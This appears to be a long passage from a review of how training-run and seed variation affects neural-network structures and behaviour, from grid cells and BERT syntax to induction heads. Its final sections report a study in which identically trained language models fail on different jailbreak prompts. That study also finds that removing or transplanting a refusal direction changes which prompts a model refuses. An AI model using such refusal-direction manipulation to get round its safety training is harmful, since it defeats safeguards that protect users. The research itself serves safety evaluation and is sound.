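The same problem affects the image networks that neuroscientists use as models of vision. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in their initialisation. The networks classified pictures about equally well, but their intermediate and higher layers represented the pictures in substantially different ways. A close match between one such network and a brain area could therefore depend on the seed.

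The warning applies mainly to deep layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024), a study of a visual area in monkeys, notes that in the data of Mehrer and colleagues, agreement between copies of one network was still above 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at the third layer. *Visual perception of liquids* (2020) found very similar activity in 100 copies of a network that differed in initialisation and data order, with almost perfect agreement in the first layer. But those networks judged a property of liquids instead of classifying objects, and the study used a different similarity measure, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

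### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that become active when an animal is at any of the locations that form a hexagonal lattice across its environment. Neuroscientists think they help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. Several groups reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop similar units. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) lists this among its main findings, for networks whose units cannot have negative activity. If such units developed in most configurations, that would suggest that the task itself calls for grid cells.

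Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to test this. Most learned to locate themselves within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 m wide, but few had grid-like units, even though a single unit with a high enough score counted as a success. What mattered was the form in which the networks had to report their position. Grid-like units did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of artificial place cells that each respond most strongly at one location and less with distance from it. They appeared when each artificial place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its centre, roughly of the form

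$$P(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centre and the second term produces the ring. The width of this target also determined the spacing of the grid.

Even suitable targets did not guarantee success. In one search through 1,086 runs with targets of this form, only one run had better grid scores than networks trained with the standard recipe, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 91% for these settings. The researchers noticed the settings because of the one good run, so the true rate is probably low.

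Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells appear robustly when their theory predicts them and are absent when it does not. According to the theory, suitable training targets favour one spatial wavelength, and units whose activity cannot be negative combine waves of that length into a hexagonal lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this is a theory of the targets rather than of path integration. They pointed out that the original researchers had obtained grid-like units from such targets in networks that received no information about movement. They also disputed the claim of robustness. The reply's experiments covered target widths of only 11 to 13 cm, whereas their own had covered 8 to 20 cm. When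 they repeated their search with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, the grid-like units were still highly sensitive to the width.

In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) take a position between the two. They consider the need for finely tuned settings "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned about the shape of the target, because the simple bump without a ring fits real place cells better. But they also think path integration is important. Without it, these targets produce two groups of grids rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which experimenters do not see in animals. Training on path integration as well makes the grids line up. They conclude that models come closest to the real system when they combine path integration, biological limits on activity,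 and an accurate, nonlinearly readable code for position.

The 11,000 networks show that a network can learn path integration without grid-like units. The proportion that developed such units is less informative, because it depends on which configurations the researchers included, and they concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before. A position error below 10 cm also does not show whether grid-like units help under unfamiliar conditions.

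Dorrell and Whittington describe evidence from an intervention in animals. Researchers removed a type of receptor from a region that includes the grid cells. This disrupted the grid cells but left other cells that respond to location intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

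## Changing a structure during training, across several seeds

Researchers can intervene on artificial networks far more easily than on animals, and can do so while the network is still learning. The usual tool is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises or rewards some property of the network. Training then pushes that property down or up while also improving performance on the task. Ablation cannot replace this kind of experiment because it does not test whether a structure mattered during learning. Repeating the training with several seeds shows whether the effect is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

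### Grammatical attention in BERT

BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text, and grammar helps with this. Linguists represent the grammatical connections in a sentence as a tree in which every word but one has a parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", the noun it describes, and the parent of "nests" is "builds", the verb it is the object of. Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one kind of connection, such as the one between adjectives and nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

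To measure it, they let each head $h$ guess the parent of word $x_i$. The guess is the word that shares the most attention with $x_i$ in either direction:

$$f_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j} \; \max\big(\alpha^{(h)}_{ij},\, \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the share of attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$. The parse score (technically, the unlabelled attachment score) uses the most accurate head for each grammatical relation. It is the percentage of words whose parent these heads predict correctly.

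They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable ("These patients do respect themselves") and the other is not ("These patients do respect himself"). A model is right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

In three ordinary runs with different seeds, nearly all of the rise in the parse score came in one short window, during a steep fall in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. A sharp improvement on BLiMP followed. An early event could have led to both, so Chen and colleagues trained more models with a different loss:

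$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ contains the words whose parent is $x_i$, and the maxima run over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically connected words, which suppresses the structure. A negative $\lambda$ promotes it, and a $\lambda$ of zero gives ordinary training. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for BLiMP.

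| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% ± 2 | 1.55 | 75% ± 5 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% ± 1 | 2.17 | 77% ± 1 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% ± 3 | 1.76 | 62% ± 5 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% ± 1 | 1.55 | 76% ± 2 |

The suppressed models never showed the sharp improvement on BLiMP, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" is a little strong, since these models still did better than guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Each setting also had only three runs. Even if every suppressed run had scored below every ordinary one, chance would produce that split one time in 20, because there are 20 ways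 to divide six scores into two groups of three.

Suppression seems to damage BERT's grammar specifically, rather than making the model worse at everything. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had about the same loss as the ordinary models had after 100,000, and about the same average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (73% and 74%). But they scored 62% on BLiMP, while the ordinary models scored 74%. The promoted models had by far the highest loss, and their GLUE average after 100,000 steps was only 59%, but their BLiMP scores did not drop.

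Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps appeared to help slightly. The loss was 0.02 lower at 100,000 steps, but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues had also chosen this duration from several because of its low loss at 100,000 steps, and choosing it that way tends to exaggerate its benefit. They think that early suppression gives a competing strategy that relies more on distant words time to develop. The suppressed runs had their own early drop in loss, starting at about step 6,000, and lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models. After longer suppression, the abrupt rise in the parse score never occurred.

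### An effect without a correlation

Yet the parse score and BLiMP showed no significant correlation across the 25 MultiBERTs. Chen and colleagues report an $R^2$ of −317 for this relationship, and −2,821 for the parse score and the loss. These cannot be squared correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. But one can also define $R^2$ by comparing a set of predictions $\hat{B}_i$ with the mean $\bar{B}$:

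$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (B_i - \hat{B}_i)^2}{\sum_i (B_i - \bar{B})^2}$$

This is negative when the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. A value of −317 implies a typical error about 18 times the standard deviation of the BLiMP scores, which could happen if the calculation used the raw parse score as the prediction. So neither number measures how closely the two quantities are related. The plot of the 25 runs is better evidence, but with so few runs, even a correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.40 to 0.40.

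Restricted range could explain the clash. Suppose grammatical ability $B$ rises with the structure $S$ only up to some threshold $S^*$:

$$B = b_0 + k \min(S, S^*)$$

If every ordinary run ends with $S$ above the threshold, the correlation between $S$ and $B$ across those runs is zero, but suppressing the structure pushes $S$ below the threshold and lowers $B$. The formula also predicts that promoting the structure will not raise $B$ above its ordinary level. Consistent with this, models in which the structure was promoted scored about the same on BLiMP as ordinary ones. Their BLiMP scores began to climb before the parse score had levelled off, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the structure only has to reach a certain strength.

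The same results would follow if the penalty worked by changing something else that every ordinary run has. Grammatically connected words are often next to each other, so a penalty on attention between them also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models gave nearby words much less attention, which alone might hurt performance on BLiMP.

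They accept that the cause could be something closely associated with the structure rather than the structure itself. To support the structure as the cause, they note that when they shifted its onset to other points in training, grammatical ability still rose afterwards. This is better evidence than the order of events in ordinary runs, but attention to nearby words may well have shifted along with the structure. Training more models with an equally strong penalty on attention between neighbouring words that have no direct grammatical connection could separate the two.

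### Neurons that respond to one class

An earlier set of experiments used a regulariser on a structure that looked useful and turned out not to be. Many neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture, which makes them attractive as explanations of how the network works. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

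Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average index from the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ suppresses selectivity. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for $\lambda$ in the BERT experiment.

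They trained 20 seeds at each setting. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on a reduced version of ImageNet, suppression lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. The 95% intervals extend less than 0.2 points either way, so chance does not plausibly explain the gain. When suppression lowered the index to 0.12, accuracy returned to its level without suppression, and further suppression lowered it more. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and strong promotion cut it to about 25%.

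Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same improvement, though one of them, ResNet20, could lose 60% of its selectivity without any change in accuracy. Selectivity therefore seems to have been harmful in ResNet18 and mostly unnecessary in the others. Part of ResNet18's gain may also have come from the penalty constraining the network in some general way, as many regularisers do.

Training with such a penalty could simply spread the information about a class over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not just moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them.

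If class-selective neurons are unnecessary, why do networks develop them? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity during training in a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell over the next few passes. Across ten networks, ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in that early phase than later, although at every stage ablating randomly chosen neurons did even more.

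They then applied a strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$) to those layers, starting at different times, with five seeds per setting. Networks penalised from the start ended up clearly less accurate. Networks that trained normally for one pass before the penalty began did about as well as those with no penalty. When the penalty covered only the first few passes, the networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 further passes. Promoting selectivity early did not help either.

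Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in a finished network are left over from an earlier phase of training in which they were needed. This would reconcile the two studies, but the strength of the penalty also matters. At $\alpha = -1$, the setting at which Leavitt and Morcos saw their largest gain, suppression from the start made little difference in ResNet-50. At $\alpha = -20$, an average index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the task loss of an untrained network that must choose among 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$). The penalty may have overwhelmed the task loss before the network had learned anything. Applying an equally large penalty to an unrelated property during the first pass would show whether the harm comes specifically from losing selectivity.

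### Induction heads and the timing of in-context learning

Induction heads in language models are a prominent example of a structure that arises together with an ability. After a text such as "A B C A B", an induction head looks back to the earlier "A B" and makes "C" more likely as the next word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training in the models that first drew attention to them. In the same window, the models abruptly got better at in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern or task from the prompt itself. Many researchers inferred that the heads give rise to in-context learning in general.

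Ordinary seeds provide little variation to test this with. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained six configurations with three seeds each, and when the induction heads emerged hardly varied between seeds.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore intervened in training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every position where a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, since an induction head could predict those by copying. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. To check that it mattered which positions were left out, and not just how many, they trained another model with the same number left out at random. After 5,000 steps, a normally trained model could continue a repeated string of random tokens 93.7% of the time, the random-masking model 93.5%, and the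 model without the copying signal 13.3%. At some point during training, 12 of the normally trained model's 128 heads matched earlier text strongly, compared with one head in the model without the copying signal.

The altered model could still learn from examples in the prompt when it could not copy the answer from them, as in completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that happened to share the right answer, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. This kind of in-context learning therefore does not depend on the sudden formation of many strong induction heads, even though the two coincide in ordinary training.

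The main comparison uses one seed per condition. Two further seeds, run on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed similar trends. A little induction survived, so the experiment cannot rule out a low threshold like the one that may explain the BERT results.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short strings of random tokens, each followed by its own repetition, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, using three seeds. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but scores on standard tests hardly changed. Disabling the strongest induction heads reduced performance on simple in-context tasks by 22.6% in the smallest models trained on ordinary text, but by only 4.9% in those trained with the repeated strings. Sabry and Belz infer that the extra heads are largely redundant.

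The evidence is weaker at one billion parameters, because the intervention seems to have failed to promote induction heads. By one count, the altered models had six, compared with 12 in the ordinary models. The ordinary models did better on the in-context tasks at this size, but this result cannot show what happens when a model has more induction heads than usual. The strings also replaced natural text, which may be why the altered models were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

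### Changing the data instead of the network

A researcher can also change the training data instead of intervening on the network's internals. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) does this with models trained to turn some English statements into questions and copy others unchanged. In some of the copied statements, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in "The dog that can swim will bark". In others, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can swim". Neither kind of copying example shows the model a question that would distinguish the two rules.

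Every model, across 50 seeds per training set, got the in-distribution questions right. None of the 50 models trained without interrupted sentences learned to move the main auxiliary, but most did when all the copied statements were interrupted. The configuration was otherwise the same, so the training data must have caused the difference.

A second task helps to answer the objection that the out-of-distribution questions contain interrupted sentences, which the first group of models had never seen. In this task, the models change past-tense sentences to the present tense, so "The dog near the cats barked" should become "The dog near the cats barks". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun writes "bark". As Qin and colleagues raised the share of interrupted sentences in training from 5% towards 50%, more seeds produced models that used the true subject, including on test sentences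 without interruptions.

The data also affected how much the seeds disagreed. Some runs kept switching between rules long after their in-distribution accuracy had settled, which Qin and colleagues measured by the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} |\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Runs with a low value nearly always ended at 0% or 100%, as long as the training sentences were varied enough. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the wrong rule, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, and more runs were unstable. Separately, models trained with fewer than five distinct sentence structures among the copied statements memorised those structures and were stable without learning a general rule. With about five to 20 structures, they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably settled on moving the main auxiliary.

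An unstable run has no fixed generalisation rule, and its final score depends on when training stops. This adds noise to $B$ and weakens its correlation with any structure. The noise may partly explain why attention to the main auxiliary was only a modest predictor in the 79 question models, which used a similar procedure. Averaging OOD accuracy over several late checkpoints would reduce the noise. Dropping unstable runs makes the two clusters clearer, but any conclusion then applies only to runs that settle.

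The experiments show that training data can determine the rule, but they do not show which internal structure mediates the effect. Sentences with interruptions might promote a certain kind of attention head, which then applies the rule, or they might change the rule in some other way.

### Mapping the paths that runs take

Timing evidence usually comes from a researcher watching one structure that she has already chosen. Hu and colleagues instead looked for stages of training automatically, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. For 40 runs of each task, they proceeded as follows:

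1. At every checkpoint, they computed 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, and put these on a common scale.
2. They fitted the hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. It treats each checkpoint as belonging to one of a few states. Each state $k$ has its own typical statistics, $\tilde{z}_t \sim N(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, and the chance of moving to another state, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$, depends only on the current one.
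3. They chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises complexity, using runs that they had held out from the fitting.
4. They drew a map of the states and the transitions that runs actually made.
5. They calculated the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state and used these shares in a linear regression on convergence time, the point at which validation accuracy passed a set level.

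A detour here is a state that some runs skip and that is associated with slower convergence in the regression. In modular addition, the fastest route led directly from the initial state to the final one, with a moderate fall in the overall size of the weights. Runs in which the weights shrank by much less or much more passed through detours. A study of three or four seeds could easily have missed one of these routes.

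The time shares accounted for 98% of the variance in convergence time in modular addition, but only 9% on CIFAR-100, the image task with a single route. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because a run that converges late necessarily spends more of its checkpoints in the states before convergence, so the time shares already contain much of the outcome. Hu and colleagues say they were not trying to forecast convergence time. A forecast would have to use only the first few states of each run.

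They did intervene on the configuration. When they added a component that stabilises training and reduced the batch size, the modular addition networks converged about 30 times faster and the detours vanished, so the configuration controls whether detours exist. In the CIFAR-100 networks without their stabilising components, runs that took the fast branch of the map converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and those that took the slow branch after about 7,300. These results don't establish whether a detour itself delays learning. Testing that would require pushing runs into or out of the detour without changing anything else. In all these tasks, they also measured how fast the networks learned, not which rule the networks applied to OOD inputs.

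### What each kind of test rules out

| Finding | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and behaviour correlate across seeds | Chance, and differences in configuration | An early event or another mechanism behind both |
| Structure forms just before the behaviour | That the behaviour arose first, without the structure | A common cause, or two things that ordinary training happens to bring about together |
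| Ablating the structure changes the behaviour | That the structure is inert in the finished model | Damage from unfamiliar internal signals, and any role during learning |
| Altering the structure in training changes the behaviour | That an earlier accident of the run produced both | Side effects of the intervention on other structures |

A training-time intervention is the strongest of the four methods because the researcher controls which runs have the structure, rather than leaving it to the random seed. The other methods are still useful, because suppressing a structure during training cannot show whether the finished model uses it or needed it only while learning. Ablation can help answer that question, and can also show whether a structure helps or hinders a behaviour. For example, flattening the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks improved the networks' use of the nesting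 rule.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. If an intervention during training has no effect, the network may have learned the behaviour in another way, or the intervention may not have changed the structure enough.

Nobody appears to have applied all four tests to one structure and one OOD rule in a large population of models. This would take little compute for small networks. The 270 bracket networks took about 25 GPU-hours, so 100 runs with a penalty on hierarchical heads and 100 with an equally strong penalty on other attention would take about a day on one GPU. Reusing seeds across the two groups would probably add little precision, since even a tiny change at the start makes two runs diverge. Varying the strength of the penalty would be more useful, because any threshold like the one suspected in BERT would appear as a point below which the nesting rule starts to fail.

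## Repeated pretraining of language models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, to produce ten language models with seven billion parameters each. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. One run therefore took roughly 600 times as much GPU time as all 270 bracket networks together. Few research groups can pay for many such runs, so most comparisons of pretraining runs rely on a few public collections.

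### The public collections

Sellam and colleagues released the 25 MultiBERTs because researchers often confuse claims about a single set of trained weights with claims about the training procedure, which should also hold when the procedure is run again. In their gender-bias test, accuracy was similar across the pretraining seeds, at about 62.6%, but the bias measure ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Someone who tested only one model could therefore have reported almost no bias or a strong one. Some of this spread came from training a classifier on top of each model, but they attribute a large part to pretraining.

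Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes to the Pythia models, giving ten per size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints. For a given size, accuracy was much the same in nearly every run. To see whether the runs also gave the same answers, they used Cohen's $\kappa$, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

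$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

By the end of training, $\kappa$ was only about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small often don't know the answer.

Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had unusual accuracy for their size. The cut-off was two standard deviations, which would flag about one run in 50 on each test by chance. These were also the only two runs with sudden spikes in the loss, which is better evidence that something went wrong.

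The largest public models come from *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who studied how well small experiments predict which training data will work best. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 data recipes, which are bodies of text with their own sources and filtering. Every recipe has three complete runs at one billion parameters. For some recipes, the standard deviation in accuracy between those runs is as high as two percentage points on most tests.

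| Collection | Pretraining runs | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 110 million | 28 for each of five runs, otherwise final models only |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of five sizes | 14–410 million | 154 per run |
| DataDecide | 3 for each of 25 recipes at the largest size | up to 1 billion | over 30,000 in total |
| Madaan and colleagues | 10 | 7 billion | 21 per run, not public as of 2025 |

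Three runs of one recipe are far too few to correlate a structure with a behaviour. But a researcher could pool all 75 of DataDecide's largest runs by subtracting each recipe's average from the measurements of structure and behaviour, which removes the differences between recipes. A correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68.

Even the 16 runs needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero would take about 240,000 GPU-hours with seven-billion-parameter models. That is ten days on 1,000 GPUs, which a large company could manage but most universities could not. Smaller models take much less computing time. One of the MultiBERTs took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, and Chang and colleagues' repeat of a one-billion-parameter DataDecide run took about 745 hours on newer GPUs.

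### When runs converge and diverge

Runs do not simply drift apart or together during pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked five seeds at each size of PolyPythias. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and they measured how much two runs' probabilities differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

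$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s) \log \frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)}$$

This is zero when the runs make identical predictions. Averaged over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of text, it went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they differ little.
2. From step 16 to 256, they become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
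3. From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge sharply as they start to use context.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly converge again, and larger models do so faster.

The models got steadily better at predicting text throughout training, even while they were diverging. The smallest ones ended about as far apart as they began. This is less striking than it sounds because untrained models make similar predictions almost by default, but it shows that models can improve at prediction without becoming more alike.

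Agreement between runs also depended on the word. Their predictions converged for frequent words and for function words such as "the", but for rare words they ended further apart than at initialisation. Common words dominate average loss, so it can hide the differences that are most useful for comparing runs.

The last phase begins at about the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The heads form at about the same time in every run, so the evidence is a match in timing rather than a correlation across runs. The researchers did not test the suggestion by intervening.

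### Refusals after identical safety training

Chang and colleagues asked whether two models pretrained on the same data and then given the same safety training would refuse the same requests. They used the 75 largest DataDecide models. For the safety training, they fine-tuned each model on example conversations, some with refusals, and then trained it to prefer the better of two answers. They did this twice for each model, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models.

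Each model answered 3,212 test prompts designed to get past its safety training, 20 times each. Another AI model classified each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and the study correlates the profiles of pairs of models. Spearman's correction adjusts the reported correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

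| What two models have in common | Average correlation between profiles |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Using a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations are all fairly high partly because some prompts are difficult for every model. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract much of this shared difficulty. The gap in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs of the same recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

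How often a model fails to refuse overall seems to depend more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. But the 95% intervals are wide, at 12–70% for the recipe and 16–59% for the run. When a different AI model judged the answers, the order reversed, with 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run. The finding about which prompts a model refuses is much better supported, because it held with both judges.

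The main judge also overestimated the average non-refusal rate, giving 52.8% compared with 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Copies of one run often write nearly the same answer, so the judge could make the same mistake on both and inflate their agreement. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Their labels also showed more agreement within a run than between runs, with a difference in correlation of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

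### Repeating a run from its own seed

To find out whether the seed or the particular run matters, Chang and colleagues retrained one of the models twice with the same seed, so that only hardware and software effects such as GPU rounding could differ. The starting weights were identical to the last bit. In a separate short test with the same seed, runs already differed after one step. By the end of the full runs, the distance between each new model's weights and the original's was about 94% of the distance between the original's weights and those of a model with a different seed.

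After safety training, models from these three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run, both on the same recipe. Sharing a seed therefore gave less than a fifth of the extra agreement that comes from sharing a run. Even that may be an overestimate, because the first repeat correlated almost as strongly with the two runs from other seeds (0.828) as with the original (0.839), so it may just be a fairly typical model. In a further test, sharing only the initialisation or only the data order made no detectable difference.

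These repeats all start from one original run, so the exact fraction could differ for other runs. But the result fits earlier evidence that tiny changes at the start of training grow until they have as much effect as a new seed. Another laboratory needs the weights of a model this size to reproduce its refusals, because the seed isn't enough.

### Do similar internals mean similar refusals?

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' internals, starting with 12 models from three pretraining runs on one recipe. For each model, they subtracted its average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones, which gives a direction in the model's internal space that earlier research had linked to refusing. These directions were nearly the same in models from the same run (average cosine similarity 0.947) but almost perpendicular in models from different runs (average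 −0.021).

This does not show that the runs refuse in different ways, because each run has its own axes, as McCann found in Pythia. When Chang and colleagues rotated one run's space to match another's, removing the direction borrowed from the other run reduced refusals about 90% as much as removing the model's own. How well a borrowed direction worked did not depend on how closely it matched the model's own, so Chang and colleagues do not conclude that the two are the same.

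A more informative comparison looks at individual prompts. A prompt's projection is how far the model's activity on it extends along the refusal direction. Take two runs of the same recipe, and let $\Delta S$ be the difference between their projections on a prompt and $\Delta B$ the difference between their non-refusal rates. The link between structure and behaviour is then

$$\text{link} = -\operatorname{corr}(\Delta S, \Delta B)$$

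calculated across prompts and corrected for noise. It is positive if the run with the larger projection tends to be the one that refuses more. In a late layer, the link was 0.575 over 72 pairs of models from the other 24 recipes. Chang and colleagues had found this layer by searching through the first 12 models, but they fixed the choice before testing the rest, so the search did not inflate the result. At an earlier layer that they had chosen by a different rule, the link was 0.306.

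They then intervened. While a model $M$ was answering, they set its projection on each prompt to the value from a model $O$ of another run, on a common scale. If $M'$ is the altered model, $M_2$ a copy of $M$ with a different safety-training seed, and $r$ the correlation between two profiles, the effect is

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_2) - r(M, O)}$$

A closure of 1 would mean that $M'$ resembles $O$ as closely as $M$ resembles its own copy. Closure averaged 0.49 over 12 such transfers. Assigning the transferred values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike, with a closure of −1.23. About half of the difference in which prompts two runs refuse therefore depends on a single internal number per prompt, at least for this recipe.

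However, the same kind of direction gave almost identical projections across runs in 21 of the 25 recipes when measured at the last token of the request, even though those runs refused different prompts. These projections mostly reflected which token the request ended with. Across the layers and positions examined, the refusal projections differed most between runs where their link with behaviour was close to zero. A general measure of internal similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether two models will refuse the same prompts, and the comparison has to focus on a quantity that the refusals depend on.

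### What one checkpoint cannot show

A company can test the weights it is about to release, and variation between training runs does not make that test less valid. The variation causes problems when people use the results to draw conclusions about the data, the safety training or the next version of the model.

In 23.4% of comparisons, testing one model from each of two data recipes for failures to refuse ranked the recipes in the opposite order from testing all six models per recipe. A single model's average failure rate was typically 3.4 points away from its recipe's true average, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three pretraining runs reduced this error to 2.0 points.

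Rankings of a model's weaknesses were even less stable. Chang and colleagues divided some of the test prompts into 91 types. The type with the highest non-refusal rate was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the safety-training seed, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Profiles were always enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. A developer who retrains a model on the same data should therefore repeat the safety tests.

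Interpretability studies have the same problem. A finding about refusals in one checkpoint may not hold in another training run, just as the head counts did not hold across the Pythia runs.

### Cheaper substitutes

Repeating only the fine-tuning with new seeds takes the least compute. In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, the safety training took about 30 GPU-hours per model, 4% of the compute needed to repeat the pretraining. Repeating the fine-tuning also measures the variance between fine-tuning runs, which most papers leave out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with different seeds and found that this variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

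But varying only the fine-tuning seed would have missed almost all of the variation in which prompts the models refuse, because copies of the same pretrained model had nearly identical refusal profiles. Varying this seed is more useful when the fine-tuning data fit more than one generalisation rule, as they did for the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues. Chang and colleagues also cite research on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed affected the answers more than changing the pretraining seed did. Which stage to repeat depends on when the behaviour develops, which a researcher may not know in advance.

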